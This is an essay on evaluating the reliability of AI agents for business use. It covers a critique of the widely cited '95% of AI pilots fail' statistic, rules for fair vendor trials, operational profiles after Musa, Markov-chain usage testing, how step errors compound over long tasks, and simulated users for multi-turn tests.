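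According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production successfully. Success meant that users or executives had described a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% included the 80% that had never run a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded by this standard. For general-purpose language models, 80% of organisations had evaluated one, 50% had piloted one and 40% had put one into production successfully.

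The confusion began in the report itself, where Challapally and colleagues described the result as a 95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions but wrote elsewhere that 95% of organisations were getting no return. A Fortune article, Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), was then headlined with the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. It also gave larger samples than the report did, citing 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Few readers could check because the report was available only through a request form, as Raynovich (2025) complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. According to Fortune (2025), investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole.

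Almost a year later, Chaney (2026) wrote in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, on the IEEE Computer Society's website, that nearly 95% of AI pilots fail to reach production, but gave no source for the figure. If the figure came from the NANDA report, Chaney misreported a share of all organisations as a share of pilots.

Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours pointed out the error about pilots and argued that the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed. If it was three, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%, even if the organisations were a random sample, which they were not. Wiblin also noted that the researchers were working on the kind of agent technology that their report recommended.

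His corrected success rate of 25% is also uncertain. The report warns that sample sizes vary by category and that organisations may define success differently. The rate also counts organisations rather than individual pilots, so a company with one successful pilot and nine failures could count as a success.

Neither figure measures an agent's reliability. Nobody counted how many requests the tools received or how many they handled correctly, and many of the tools were probably not agents. A reliable agent can fail this test because employees do not want to use it, and unwillingness to adopt new tools was the highest-rated barrier in the report's survey. An unreliable agent can also pass if its successes are valuable and its mistakes do little harm.

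*Measuring Agents in Production* is much better documented. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, received 306 survey responses, and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilots. They published their questions and the number of answers behind each result, so a reader can see, for example, that the 74% figure for reliance on human checking is based on only 31 responses. They also disclosed that participants were likely to come from their own professional networks.

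The study shows how teams manage unreliable agents. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Many limited what their agents could do or had experts approve the results. But because the researchers set out to study working systems, they would have missed many agents that companies had abandoned. They did not report a failure probability, and they presented their findings as evidence of what teams do rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

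### Rules for a fair trial

A buyer can prevent most of these problems by agreeing on a few rules with the vendor before the trial. The vendor first freezes the agent, including its model version, instructions, tools and settings. The buyer then picks test requests from its own work and keeps them hidden until the agent runs. Because the buyer picks them after the freeze, nobody could have tuned the agent to them.

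Both sides also agree in writing on what counts as a failure, how many demands the trial will include, what help the agent may receive and what result is good enough. A log records every run, including crashes, restarts and human interventions.

Before a frozen trial, the vendor can still spend several weeks adapting the agent to the buyer by connecting systems, working through practice requests and fixing faults, as long as none of those results count. The buyer should keep the test requests secret but describe the whole service and provide practice examples of each kind of request. Otherwise the agent might fail because nobody had mentioned a requirement.

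The buyer does most of the work: collecting the requests, removing private information where necessary and deciding what the correct outcomes are. Pan and colleagues describe two teams that spent months collecting and labelling data. Once the vendor has seen the hidden requests, the buyer needs a new sample to test a repaired version of the agent, though the old requests remain useful for practice.

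A vendor that freezes its version may have to enter an older one when a better one already exists. The vendor also has to pay for trial runs without a guaranteed sale, which is harder for a small company. The buyer has to repeat at least part of the test when the vendor later changes the model. One team in the study found that new models could break its workflows, and it kept older models running as well.

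Buyers can reduce these costs by comparing all the vendors on shared practice requests and giving only the winner the hidden test. If the winner fails, the buyer needs to test the runner-up on a fresh sample. The buyer should decide beforehand how many vendors may take the hidden test, since each additional vendor is another chance to accept a bad agent through luck.

A full trial makes sense for the billing agent because a wrongly closed account may be hard to restore. For a cheap tool that drafts text for an employee to check, a trial could cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. Its buyer could reasonably skip the hidden sample but still keep a complete log, which costs little and shows how often employees correct the drafts.

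## How to describe real usage as an operational profile

A fair trial needs requests like those the agent will receive, in roughly the same proportions. A company with complete records can sample past requests at random. Often, though, the records have gaps, privacy rules keep testers from seeing them, or the agent will do work that nobody has logged. The company then has to estimate which kinds of requests to expect and how common each will be.

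An operational profile is useful even when a company has good records. The company can use it to check whether a small sample has missed an important kind of request, and to recalculate the failure probability when the mix of requests changes.

### Musa's method

In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a systematic way to build an operational profile. He wrote in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that such profiles were originally meant to make tests realistic enough for reliability measurements to reflect actual use.

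Koziolek's *Operational Profiles for Software Reliability* breaks the method into five profiles, each more detailed than the last. The customer profile groups the organisations that buy the system and gives each group's share of the total. In Koziolek's example, 70% are small companies and 30% are large ones. The user profile then divides each group by role. If 90% of the users in each group are regular users and 10% are administrators, regular users at small companies make up 63% of the total (0.7 × 0.9) and administrators at small companies make up 7%. Regular users at large companies make up 27%, and administrators there make up 3%.

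Koziolek suggests counting job roles to get these figures, but that gives each role's share of users, and a test needs each role's share of requests. If 10% of users are administrators and each sends ten times as many requests as a regular user, administrators send more than half of all requests.

Engineers next list the system's modes, such as normal and overloaded traffic, or use by beginners and by experts. They break each mode into functions, which are tasks as the designers define them. A typical functional profile has between 50 and 300 functions. Finally, they match the functions to operations, which are the tasks the finished software carries out. One function can become several operations; for example, changing an item in an online shop might mean deleting the old one and adding a new one. A small project can skip some of these steps, and a system with a single customer needs no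 customer profile.

Musa and Williams teach a shorter version in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (2014). The team first identifies everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other computer systems and the software itself. It then lists the operations, asks experts to review the list, finds out how often each operation occurs, and divides each rate by the total.

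*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a complete example for a telephone service called Fone Follower. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their calls and faxes. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voicemail.

| Operation | Probability |
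|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of a section of the number database | 0.009 |
| Adding a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Deleting a subscriber | 0.0005 |
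| Recovery from hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Musa adapted the example from an AT&T project and changed some details to protect proprietary data, so the table illustrates a profile rather than recording one service's traffic. Seven operations make up 99% of use. A tester who divided 500 test cases in these proportions would assign 75 to fax calls and four or five to the database audit, and would probably never test recovery from a hardware failure.

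Estimates of the staff time needed to build an operational profile vary. Koziolek reports Musa's figure of about one staff month for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and an 18-month schedule. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) gives Musa's figure for a project of that size as about two months, and reports a range from one person-week to one person-year across projects. Musa and Williams allow roughly half an hour of staff time per operation. At that rate, profiling a billing agent with twenty kinds of request would take about ten hours, though cleaning up poor records could take much longer.

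### Building a profile for an agent

Musa and Williams say an operation ends when control returns to the system and a new operation can start. It is less obvious when a customer's dispute ends. The customer may write on Monday, send a bank statement on Tuesday and complain on Friday that the refund has not arrived. The company needs a written rule for which messages belong to the same demand. For example, a demand could start with the first message about a problem and include every later message about that problem until a week passes without one.

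This rule affects the shares as well as the failure rates. Suppose 1,000 demands consist of 700 routine questions, 250 disputes and 50 closures, and customers reopen 100 of the disputes once. If the ticket system gives each reopened dispute a new number, the log will contain 350 disputes among 1,100 tickets, and disputes will seem to make up 32% of demands instead of 25%.

The company then groups the demands by features that it can see before the agent starts and that are likely to predict difficulty. For a billing dispute, these might include the number of disputed charges, the age of the oldest charge and whether the customer has attached a document. A label such as "escalated to a supervisor" is unsuitable because it describes how a past attempt ended, so nobody can apply it to a new request. A group defined by bad outcomes will also necessarily have a high failure rate. Musa's table does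 separate answered calls from unanswered ones, but a tester can decide in advance whether anyone will answer.

A company can stop dividing a group when splitting it further would not change any decision. If it draws test requests at random from all disputes, the sample will contain one-charge and ten-charge disputes in roughly the right proportions without separate groups for them. Separate groups become useful when the agent's failure rates differ between the two kinds and their proportions may change, or when one kind is so rare that a random sample could miss it.

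Requests of the same type can vary widely. Customers misspell words, mix languages, leave out their account number or attach a photograph of a crumpled invoice. The company's data varies too. For example, an account may have a duplicate, or a payment may still be pending. The log should record these details with each request, because a test on tidy paraphrases and clean accounts would miss many of the reasons an agent fails.

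Koziolek describes two ways to record such combinations. An explicit profile gives a probability for every combination of features, which means 24 probabilities for three request types, two languages, attachments or none, and clean or faulty account data. An implicit profile gives the shares for each feature separately. It needs nine figures here, but it is valid only if the features are independent. Suppose 25% of enquiries are disputes and 20% of all enquiries have an attachment. If disputes and attachments were independent, 5% of enquiries would be disputes with attachments. But if 60% of disputes have an attachment, the true share is 15%, and a test built from the separate figures would include only a third as many of these cases as it should.

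Sampling whole past requests avoids this problem because each request keeps its original combination of wording, documents and account data. The tester also has to restore the account to the state it was in when the request arrived. Otherwise the agent may find that a clerk has already paid the refund.

In his StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa tells testers to choose among the different kinds of input within an operation with equal probability. This helps them find faults in unusual cases, but it does not suit an acceptance test because it can distort the failure rate. Suppose 90% of disputes concern one charge and the agent fails on 5% of them, while the other 10% concern several charges and it fails on 35%. Its failure rate on disputes is 8%, but a test with equal numbers of both kinds would put it at 20%. An acceptance test should keep the real proportions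 within each operation or correct for the difference afterwards.

The company can now count the demands over a period long enough to include month-end, price rises and holidays, since a quiet fortnight may contain few disputes. A language model can sort thousands of tickets into groups, but people should check a random sample of its labels. They should also check clerks' labels, because a busy clerk may file a closure as a general account change. A test built from the counts would then have too few closures, though a random sample of whole requests would avoid this because it doesn't depend on the labels.

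### Building a profile without logs

A company that has never used an agent usually has records from the people who did the work before. For billing, these include call notes, emails, refund approvals and closure forms. According to the StickyMinds article, software teams often don't know how much usage data their own company has, because the business side keeps it. The article also says that a new product usually has a business case. To show that the product can make money, the business case must estimate how often customers will use each function. A buyer should treat this estimate cautiously if its author wanted the project approved.

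Where records are missing, an observer can watch staff during randomly chosen hours and note each request. Observation also reveals steps that tickets don't record, such as a clerk asking a colleague what an unclear invoice means. A survey is cheaper but relies on memory, and staff may remember one furious customer better than thirty routine questions, so it is more useful for discovering kinds of request than for estimating how common each kind is.

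When no data exist, Musa and Williams suggest the Delphi method, in which several experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. If the experts cannot tell rare operations apart, the team can group them and give each the same probability. *Systematic Operational Profile Development for Software Components*, by Shukla, Carrington and Strooper, combines actual usage data with assumptions about intended use. A company could do the same by counting the requests it already receives and estimating only those the agent will make possible.

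Experts can still be wrong, particularly about systems that people use directly. Strigini and Littlewood warn that judgements made before release are often inaccurate because people use new functions in unforeseen ways. Writing down a range of plausible profiles is safer than settling on one.

Suppose the company believes that closures will make up 2% to 10% of enquiries, disputes 20% to 35%, and routine questions the rest. With the billing agent's respective failure rates of 30%, 8% and 1%, the overall failure probability is 3.0% for the most favourable mix and 6.4% for the least favourable. Both exceed the company's limit of 2.5%, so it can reject the agent without refining the profile. If an agent had half those failure rates, its overall failure probability would be between 1.5% and 3.2%. The decision would then depend on the mix, so the company would have good reason to spend a few weeks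 counting enquiries.

### How much the mix matters

HIP-LLM, a method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in November 2025, weights test results by the operational profile. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower types of task. It estimates a success rate for each type from test results, then averages the rates within each domain, weighting each type by its share of usage in the profile. It then averages the dom​ains' rates in the same way.

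The method also lets results on one type inform the estimate for related types, which helps when a type has few tests. In simplified form, if the agent succeeds on C of N tests of one type, the estimate is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Here μ is the average success rate expected in that domain, and ν is the number of imaginary tests that expectation counts for. Suppose an agent succeeds on six of ten closures, and similar work suggests a μ of 90% and a ν of 10. The estimate becomes (6 + 9) / 20, or 75%, instead of 60%. HIP-LLM treats μ and ν as uncertain and estimates them from the tests. It also repeats the calculation over a range of starting assumptions and reports the range of results. Pooling can mislead when one type is much harder than the others in its domain, as closures are for the billing agent, but its effect shrinks as tests accumulate.

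GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on the two reading tests. Its overall success rate is 83.8% if 80% of the work resembles the easier test, and 62.3% if only 20% does. These mixes are illustrative; in their main experiments, the researchers set the shares by the number of questions in each dataset.

That choice gives coding only 15% of the total weight, because the reading datasets contain more questions. Weighting GPT-4o's raw scores this way gives an overall success rate of about 68%. Someone who used it only for the paper's mix of coding tasks would see a success rate of about 43%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say dataset sizes are not a suitable profile for real deployments.

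Researchers disagree about how precise a profile has to be. According to Koziolek, Musa (1994) found in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* that the error in the failure rate was less than a fifth of the error in the estimated probabilities. Koziolek concludes that developers need not spend much effort on precision. But Chen, Mathur and Rego found in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* that errors in reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. They simulated programs and applied reliability growth models, which predict how the failure rate changes as developers fix faults, so their result may not apply to an agent that doesn't change during the test.

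For a fixed agent, the effect follows from the weighted sum:

error in θ = Δp₁θ₁ + Δp₂θ₂ + … + Δp_Kθ_K

Each Δp is the error in one share. These errors add up to zero, so a wrong profile would not affect the reliability estimate if every type had the same failure rate. The error in the estimate grows with the differences between the failure rates.

Musa's ratio does not hold for the billing agent. If the company estimates closures at 4% of demands instead of 5%, and scales the other shares up to fill the gap, it underestimates the failure probability by 6% of its value, about a third of the 20% error in the share. But if it estimates routine questions at 56% instead of 70%, also a 20% error, it predicts 5.7% failures instead of 4.2%, which is 36% too high. Large shares need particular care because an error in them moves many demands into groups with quite different failure rates.

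Strigini and Littlewood note that in theory a wrong profile could produce any estimate between 0 and 1. The billing agent's lowest and highest failure rates limit its estimate to between 1% and 30%, but that range is still too wide to be useful. Profile errors have also affected real projects. The Bell Labs paper *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes a gap between expected reliability and the reliability measured in a beta test to differences in the operational profile.

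### How to express uncertainty about a share

A share counted from a small log may be far from the truth. One way to allow for this is to imagine adding s further demands of unknown type to the log. If m of the M logged demands are closures, the share lies between

m / (s + M) and (m + s) / (s + M)

The lower limit is calculated as if none of the imaginary demands were closures, and the upper limit as if all of them were. The weight given to prior ignorance is s, which is commonly set to 2. Statisticians call this the imprecise Dirichlet model. Like HIP-LLM, it uses a range of starting assumptions instead of a single one.

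| Closures in the log | Range with s = 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 4.8% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 of 40 | 4.8% to 9.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 20 of 400 | 5.0% to 5.5% | 3.1% to 7.6% |

The first row shows why a type that never appears in a short log should not get a share of zero. Under the formula, its share could be as high as 4.8%, which happens to be close to the true share of closures in the example.

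The other rows show that the formula covers uncertainty about the starting assumption but not random variation in which demands arrived during the logging period. With 400 demands, it gives a range half a percentage point wide, while the ordinary confidence interval is nine times as wide. A buyer who used only the narrower range would be overconfident.

The company can use the wider interval to calculate a range for the failure probability. If routine questions and disputes keep their ratio of 70 to 25, a closure share of 3.1% gives a failure probability of 3.7%, and a share of 7.6% gives 4.9%. With only 40 logged demands, the failure probability ranges from 3.0% to 7.4%. Neither interval accounts for bias in the log. If customers make most of their closure requests by telephone, counting more chats will narrow the interval without correcting the estimated share.

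### What past usage can miss

Users learn what a system cannot do and stop asking for it, so its logs can understate demand. Suppose the company's old chatbot could never close an account. In a month, closures might account for 80 of 8,000 chats and 420 of 2,000 telephone calls, which is 1% of chats but 5% of all enquiries. If the agent will also take over the telephone work, combining the channels corrects the share. The company can also look at abandoned chats, searches on its help pages and complaints, and ask staff what customers have given up requesting. Some demand will not show up in any of these sources, so the range of plausible profiles should include types of request that the logs lack.

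Koziolek reports a related objection that Whittaker and Voas raised in 2000, that people often use software in ways its developers did not intend, and testing by expected frequency leaves those uses poorly tested. They also objected that Musa's few environmental variables oversimplify the influence of operating systems and other software. Both criticisms apply to agents, which may get an unusual request while the account system is slow. Drawing test cases from real logs helps because the logs include strange requests that no designer would have listed. The company should also record tool delays and outages and reproduce them in the test.

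Rare demands can cause most of the harm even when they cause a minority of the failures. Suppose a failed routine question costs the company $5, a failed dispute $50 and a wrongly handled closure $500. Per hundred enquiries, the billing agent's failures would cost about $3.50 on routine questions, $100 on disputes and $750 on closures. Closures would account for 36% of the failures but 88% of the cost. A profile alone doesn't show this because it records frequency, not severity. The company can set a separate limit for serious failures and give rare types extra tests, as long as it weights each type by its real frequency when it calculates the overall rate. Musa also adjusted his tests for critical operations.

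Privacy law or company policy may prevent a vendor, or the buyer's own testers, from reading customers' messages. Authorised staff can still measure the shares by labelling the messages inside the company's systems and releasing only the totals. Realistic test requests are harder to provide. Replacing names and account numbers is usually safe for the test, provided that the replacements match the records the agent will look up. Rewriting the whole message is riskier because it may correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing details that made the request difficult.

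Published usage data can fill some gaps. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to an OpenAI report on how different groups use ChatGPT, and to Clio, a system that gathers statistics on AI use while protecting privacy. Both cover users of general assistants, so they can help identify kinds of request to look for, but each kind's share of requests may be quite different among one company's customers.

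Introducing the agent can change what people ask. Customers who once waited twenty minutes on the telephone may send a trivial question if they can get an answer in seconds. If routine questions increase by half and nothing else changes, the billing agent's failure probability falls from 4.2% to 3.4%, but the number of failures rises slightly because the agent fails on a few of the extra questions. Strigini and Littlewood add that a new function can change how often people use the existing ones.

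If only the shares change, the company can put the new shares into the formula without repeating the tests. This doesn't work if the requests within a type also become harder, for example because customers start sending disputes they used to take to a lawyer. No one can rule this out before release, so the company has to compare the profile with live use and update it.

A written profile also helps if the agent later fails more often than promised. Strigini and Littlewood recommend that the client approve the profile along with the reliability requirements. Otherwise, the supplier and the client may argue about whether the software is worse than promised or the client is using it differently than expected.

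## How to generate whole test sessions from a usage model

An operational profile gives the share of each kind of request, but a request is often just the start of a session. A customer who disputes a charge may later add a date, correct the amount or decide to close the account instead. To measure how often the agent fails on whole sessions, the company needs test sessions that follow the same paths as real ones, in realistic proportions.

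### Cleanroom and the usage chain

In statistical usage testing, a random process generates test cases with the probabilities they would have in real use. Strigini and Littlewood point out that this supports an estimate of reliability and also tends to reveal the most frequent failures first, so early repairs improve reliability the most.

This kind of testing was part of Cleanroom software engineering, which Harlan Mills and colleagues developed at IBM. Whittaker (1992) describes in *Markov chain techniques for software testing and reliability analysis* how Cleanroom combined this testing with a written specification and a verified design. Testers at the time usually gave each input a single fixed probability. Whittaker and Thomason (1994) objected in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* that the probability of an input changes as people use the software.

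They proposed modelling usage as a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A state describes the user's current situation in enough detail to predict what the user may do next. The next move depends only on that state, not on how the user reached it.

Their example is a menu with five items, three of which work only after the user has defined a project. The state records where the cursor is and whether a project exists, which makes ten combinations. A few more states represent the other screens and the start and end of the session. Testers estimate the probability of each move by counting moves in records of an earlier version or a prototype. If they have no records, they make every possible move from a state equally likely. A computer then generates each session by choosing one random move after another until it reaches the end.

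Testers can calculate many properties of these sessions before running any. In the menu example, a session has 20.1 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, recommend checking such figures against what people know about the service, and changing the model if the two disagree. JUMBL's *MBST Description* presents software tools that check a usage model, generate test cases from it and record whether each move passed or failed.

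### A chain for the billing agent

A small chain shows how this works for the billing agent. The customer sends a request and the agent replies. After each reply, there is a 30% chance that the customer sends a follow-up to add or correct something, and the agent replies again. Otherwise the session ends. The probability of exactly k follow-ups is therefore 0.3ᵏ × 0.7.

| Corrections in the session | Calculation | Share of sessions |
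|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 70% |
| One | 0.3 × 0.7 | 21% |
| Two | 0.3² × 0.7 | 6.3% |
| Three or more | 0.3³ | 2.7% |

To generate a session, the computer first draws a request from the operational profile, such as a dispute about a double charge. After each reply from the agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the customer makes a correction if the number is below 0.3. Draws of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.81 produce a session with two corrections.

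A demonstration without corrections leaves out the 30% of sessions that contain them, and these are probably harder than the rest. Suppose the billing agent fails on 2% of sessions without a correction and 9.3% of sessions with one or more. Its overall failure rate is still 4.2%, but a test made up of single messages would measure 2%, and the company would wrongly think the agent was below its 2.5% limit.

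The chain assumes that a customer who has already corrected the agent twice is no more likely to correct it again than anyone else. The company can check this in its logs. If the chance of another correction rises to 50% after the first, 7.5% of sessions will have three or more corrections, not 2.7%. The company can fix this by splitting the state "agent has replied" into "first reply" and "later reply", each with its own probabilities. Poore and Trammell call this state-splitting and warn that it increases the number of states.

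### Recording results and deciding when to stop

Whittaker and Thomason record the test results in a second chain. It starts with the same states and moves as the usage chain, but with every count at zero. Each time a test session makes a move, that move's count goes up by one. When the software fails, the tester inserts a failure state at that point. This state leads to the end if the session cannot continue, and otherwise to the next state in the session. After a repair, the tester starts a new chain for the new version.

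As testing continues without failures, the observed proportions approach the probabilities in the usage chain. Whittaker and Thomason measure the remaining difference as

D = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j in the usage chain, and qᵢⱼ is the share of moves from i that went to j in the tests. The weight πᵢ is the long-run share of visits that go to state i. D is zero when the two chains match. Testers can calculate it only after the tests have used every move at least once, which took 26 sessions in one run of the menu example and 40 in another. Testers stop when D has fallen below a chosen threshold and has changed little for some time.

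Suppose the company runs 200 billing sessions with 280 replies, and customers correct 80 of them. That is 29%, close to the expected 30%, and D is about 0.0003. If eight of the sessions end in failure after the last reply, D rises to about 0.016. But D would be almost as high, at 0.015, if nothing had failed and customers had corrected only 20% of replies. D can therefore show that the tests don't yet resemble expected use, but it cannot replace an upper confidence bound on the failure probability or reveal a mistake in the usage chain itself.

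The second chain also gives the probability that a session has no failure, which here is 192 out of 200, or 96%. The chain is more useful when usage changes. The agent failed after 2.9% of its replies. If customers began to correct half of all replies, and the agent still failed after 2.9% of them, 5.7% of sessions would fail.

### How step failures compound

Longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to fail. If a task has N independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability pᴺ. At 95% per step, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time.

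Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The model roughly fit results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. From the 59-minute figure, Ord's formula predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks and 99% success only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord called the evidence suggestive and did not claim that the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

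The formula's result can be too high or too low even when the average success rate per step is correct. In each row below, that average is 95% before any recovery.

| Ten-step tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Independent, equally difficult steps | 60% |
| The agent recovers from half of its errors | 78% |
| Nine steps always succeed and one succeeds half the time | 50% |
| In half the tasks every step succeeds; in the rest each has a 90% chance | 67% |

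Agents often recover from their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using computers and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help. The rate was 55% on the computer-use tasks and 33% on the web tasks, although different models did the two sets. By contrast, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But this study covered only failed runs, so it necessarily missed runs in which agents recovered and went on to succeed. It also used a language model to annotate the runs.

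Errors also tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a tool call that departs from the usual successful path makes the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

Clustered errors make recovery harder, but they do not always lower the success rate. The first pair of error rates gives a long-run average of 3.3%. If any error is fatal, an agent with these rates completes 50 steps about 21% of the time, compared with 19% for an agent with the same average rate and independent errors. The first agent succeeds more often because more of its errors fall in runs that have already failed.

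Recent measurements of success against task length fall both above and below the formula's predictions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks that required calls to other software. The models completed 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model had solved. Multiplying their success rates on the separate subtasks predicted only 41.4%.

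Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not require an agent to pass every intermediate check. The median successful run made only 14 calls for 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones. Failures were also concentrated. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent left the system in the correct state but gave an unacceptable final answer, and 167 of those runs came from two of the simulated environments.

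In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), success on one task fell much faster than the formula predicts. The agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one item at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-step chains, which implies about 76% for sixteen-step chains, but it succeeded on only 13% of those. Every published success rate on this task is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but a gap that large is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The models were mostly small or old, and current ones would probably do far better.

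On Mittal's four synthetic tasks, the geometric formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A formula that assumes a constant error rate can therefore describe the overall decline fairly well even when errors become more frequent during a run.

The type of work matters as well as its length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models tasks that would take a human from a few minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

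The company should therefore run whole sessions at the lengths it expects in use, and report failures separately for short and long ones. Multiplying step success rates can give a rough warning before testing, but it is a poor basis for accepting an agent, because the company can't tell from the log how many steps had to succeed or which errors the agent could have repaired.

### Where the chain breaks for agents

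A customer can write anything to an agent, rather than choosing from the handful of inputs a menu offers. Two messages that both count as "corrects the amount" may differ enough that the agent handles one and fails on the other. The next message can also depend on something the customer mentioned five turns earlier.

Coarse states may still be good enough for predicting averages. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) tracked how often language models came to agree with the other side in conversations that began in disagreement. Individual conversations varied widely, but a chain that used only the previous turn predicted the average rate of agreement at each turn about as well as one that used the previous two. A chain that used no previous turns had nearly twice the error. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) also reports that a model's behaviour in one turn tends to carry over to the next. Both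 results concern language models, so they do not prove that customers are equally predictable.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a way to build states from agent logs and test them. Software groups similar steps into states, estimates how likely each move between them is, and checks whether a model with longer memory would fit better. In simulations, the full test accepted all 30 datasets from a chain with one step of memory and rejected all 15 from a chain with two. A simpler check based only on the length of successful runs rejected none of those 15. The researchers validated the method on controlled traces and left raw benchmark logs for later work.

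A more basic problem is that the agent's replies affect what the customer does next. Whittaker and Thomason keep the usage chain fixed throughout testing, but a 30% correction rate depends partly on the quality of the replies. Suppose customers correct 90% of replies that contain a mistake or omission, and add something after 10% of the others. An agent with mistakes or omissions in 25% of its replies will face corrections after 30% of them (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). If only 10% of its replies have them, the figure is 18%. If the company tests the better agent with the old rate, it will include too many sessions with corrections and may underestimate the agent's reliability.

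### Richer states, replays and generated conversations

The company can add details to the chain's states, such as whether the last reply contained a mistake and whether the customer has already supplied a date. This lets the correction rate depend on the agent's behaviour, but each extra detail multiplies the number of states. Three request types, four possible numbers of earlier corrections and three yes-or-no details make 96 states. In 1,000 logged sessions, only about 27 would have three or more corrections, far too few to estimate all the moves that follow. Poore and Trammell accept that some systems have too many important paths to test adequately, and recommend restricting what users can do if possible, which is easier with a menu than with a chat window.

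Whittaker and Thomason suggest making the inputs more abstract, which is an easier way to limit the number of states. The billing chain could have a single input called "corrects the amount", and the tester could draw the actual wording from past messages.

Replaying recorded sessions requires no defined states and, like sampling whole past requests, keeps the original details. But a replayed user cannot react to a new answer. Suppose a clerk asked which of two charges was wrong, and the customer replied, "The second one." The new agent finds the duplicate charge itself and asks whether the customer wants a refund or a credit. The replayed reply is still "The second one," so the agent gives a credit the customer never requested, and the test counts a failure that the replay caused.

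A replay can also hide the agent's mistakes, because the recorded customer will never object when the agent misunderstands something that the clerk understood. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that a recording does not contain the right user response to every answer a different agent might give. Replays remain suitable for requests that the agent can complete without asking anything. For longer sessions, the company can give the agent a recorded conversation up to some point and judge only its next reply. This tests that reply fairly, but it does not measure how the agent's own mistakes accumulate, because somebody else created the earlier conversation.

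In a generated conversation, a language model plays the customer and reacts to the agent, following instructions about what the customer wants and knows. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulator with too much freedom could drift from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time, while a fixed script could not adapt. *TurnFlow* therefore divides the simulator's work into three steps. A language model reads the agent's reply and notes what the agent asked, missed or got wrong. Fixed rules then decide whether the user should correct the agent, supply information or move on, and a language model writes the message. Human auditors reviewed 100 scenarios and found that in 87, the user's constraints were plausible, the final challenge followed from the conversation and the scoring was valid.

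This design can keep the statistical part of a usage chain. For the billing agent, the rules could trigger a correction after 90% of replies that contain a mistake and an addition after 10% of the other replies, while the language model supplied the wording. The correction rate would then depend on how often the agent being tested made mistakes.

Building the simulated user from past conversations can bias the test, a problem that *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) analyses mathematically. Suppose someone labels an old session "customer corrected the agent twice" and instructs the simulator to reproduce it. The simulated customer will try to make two corrections even if the new agent gets everything right, because the label depends on the old agent's mistakes. The paper proves that this bias can make evaluation results extremely variable when the agent changes. It recommends instructions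 based on what was true before the conversation, such as the customer's goal, or instructions that change at each step.

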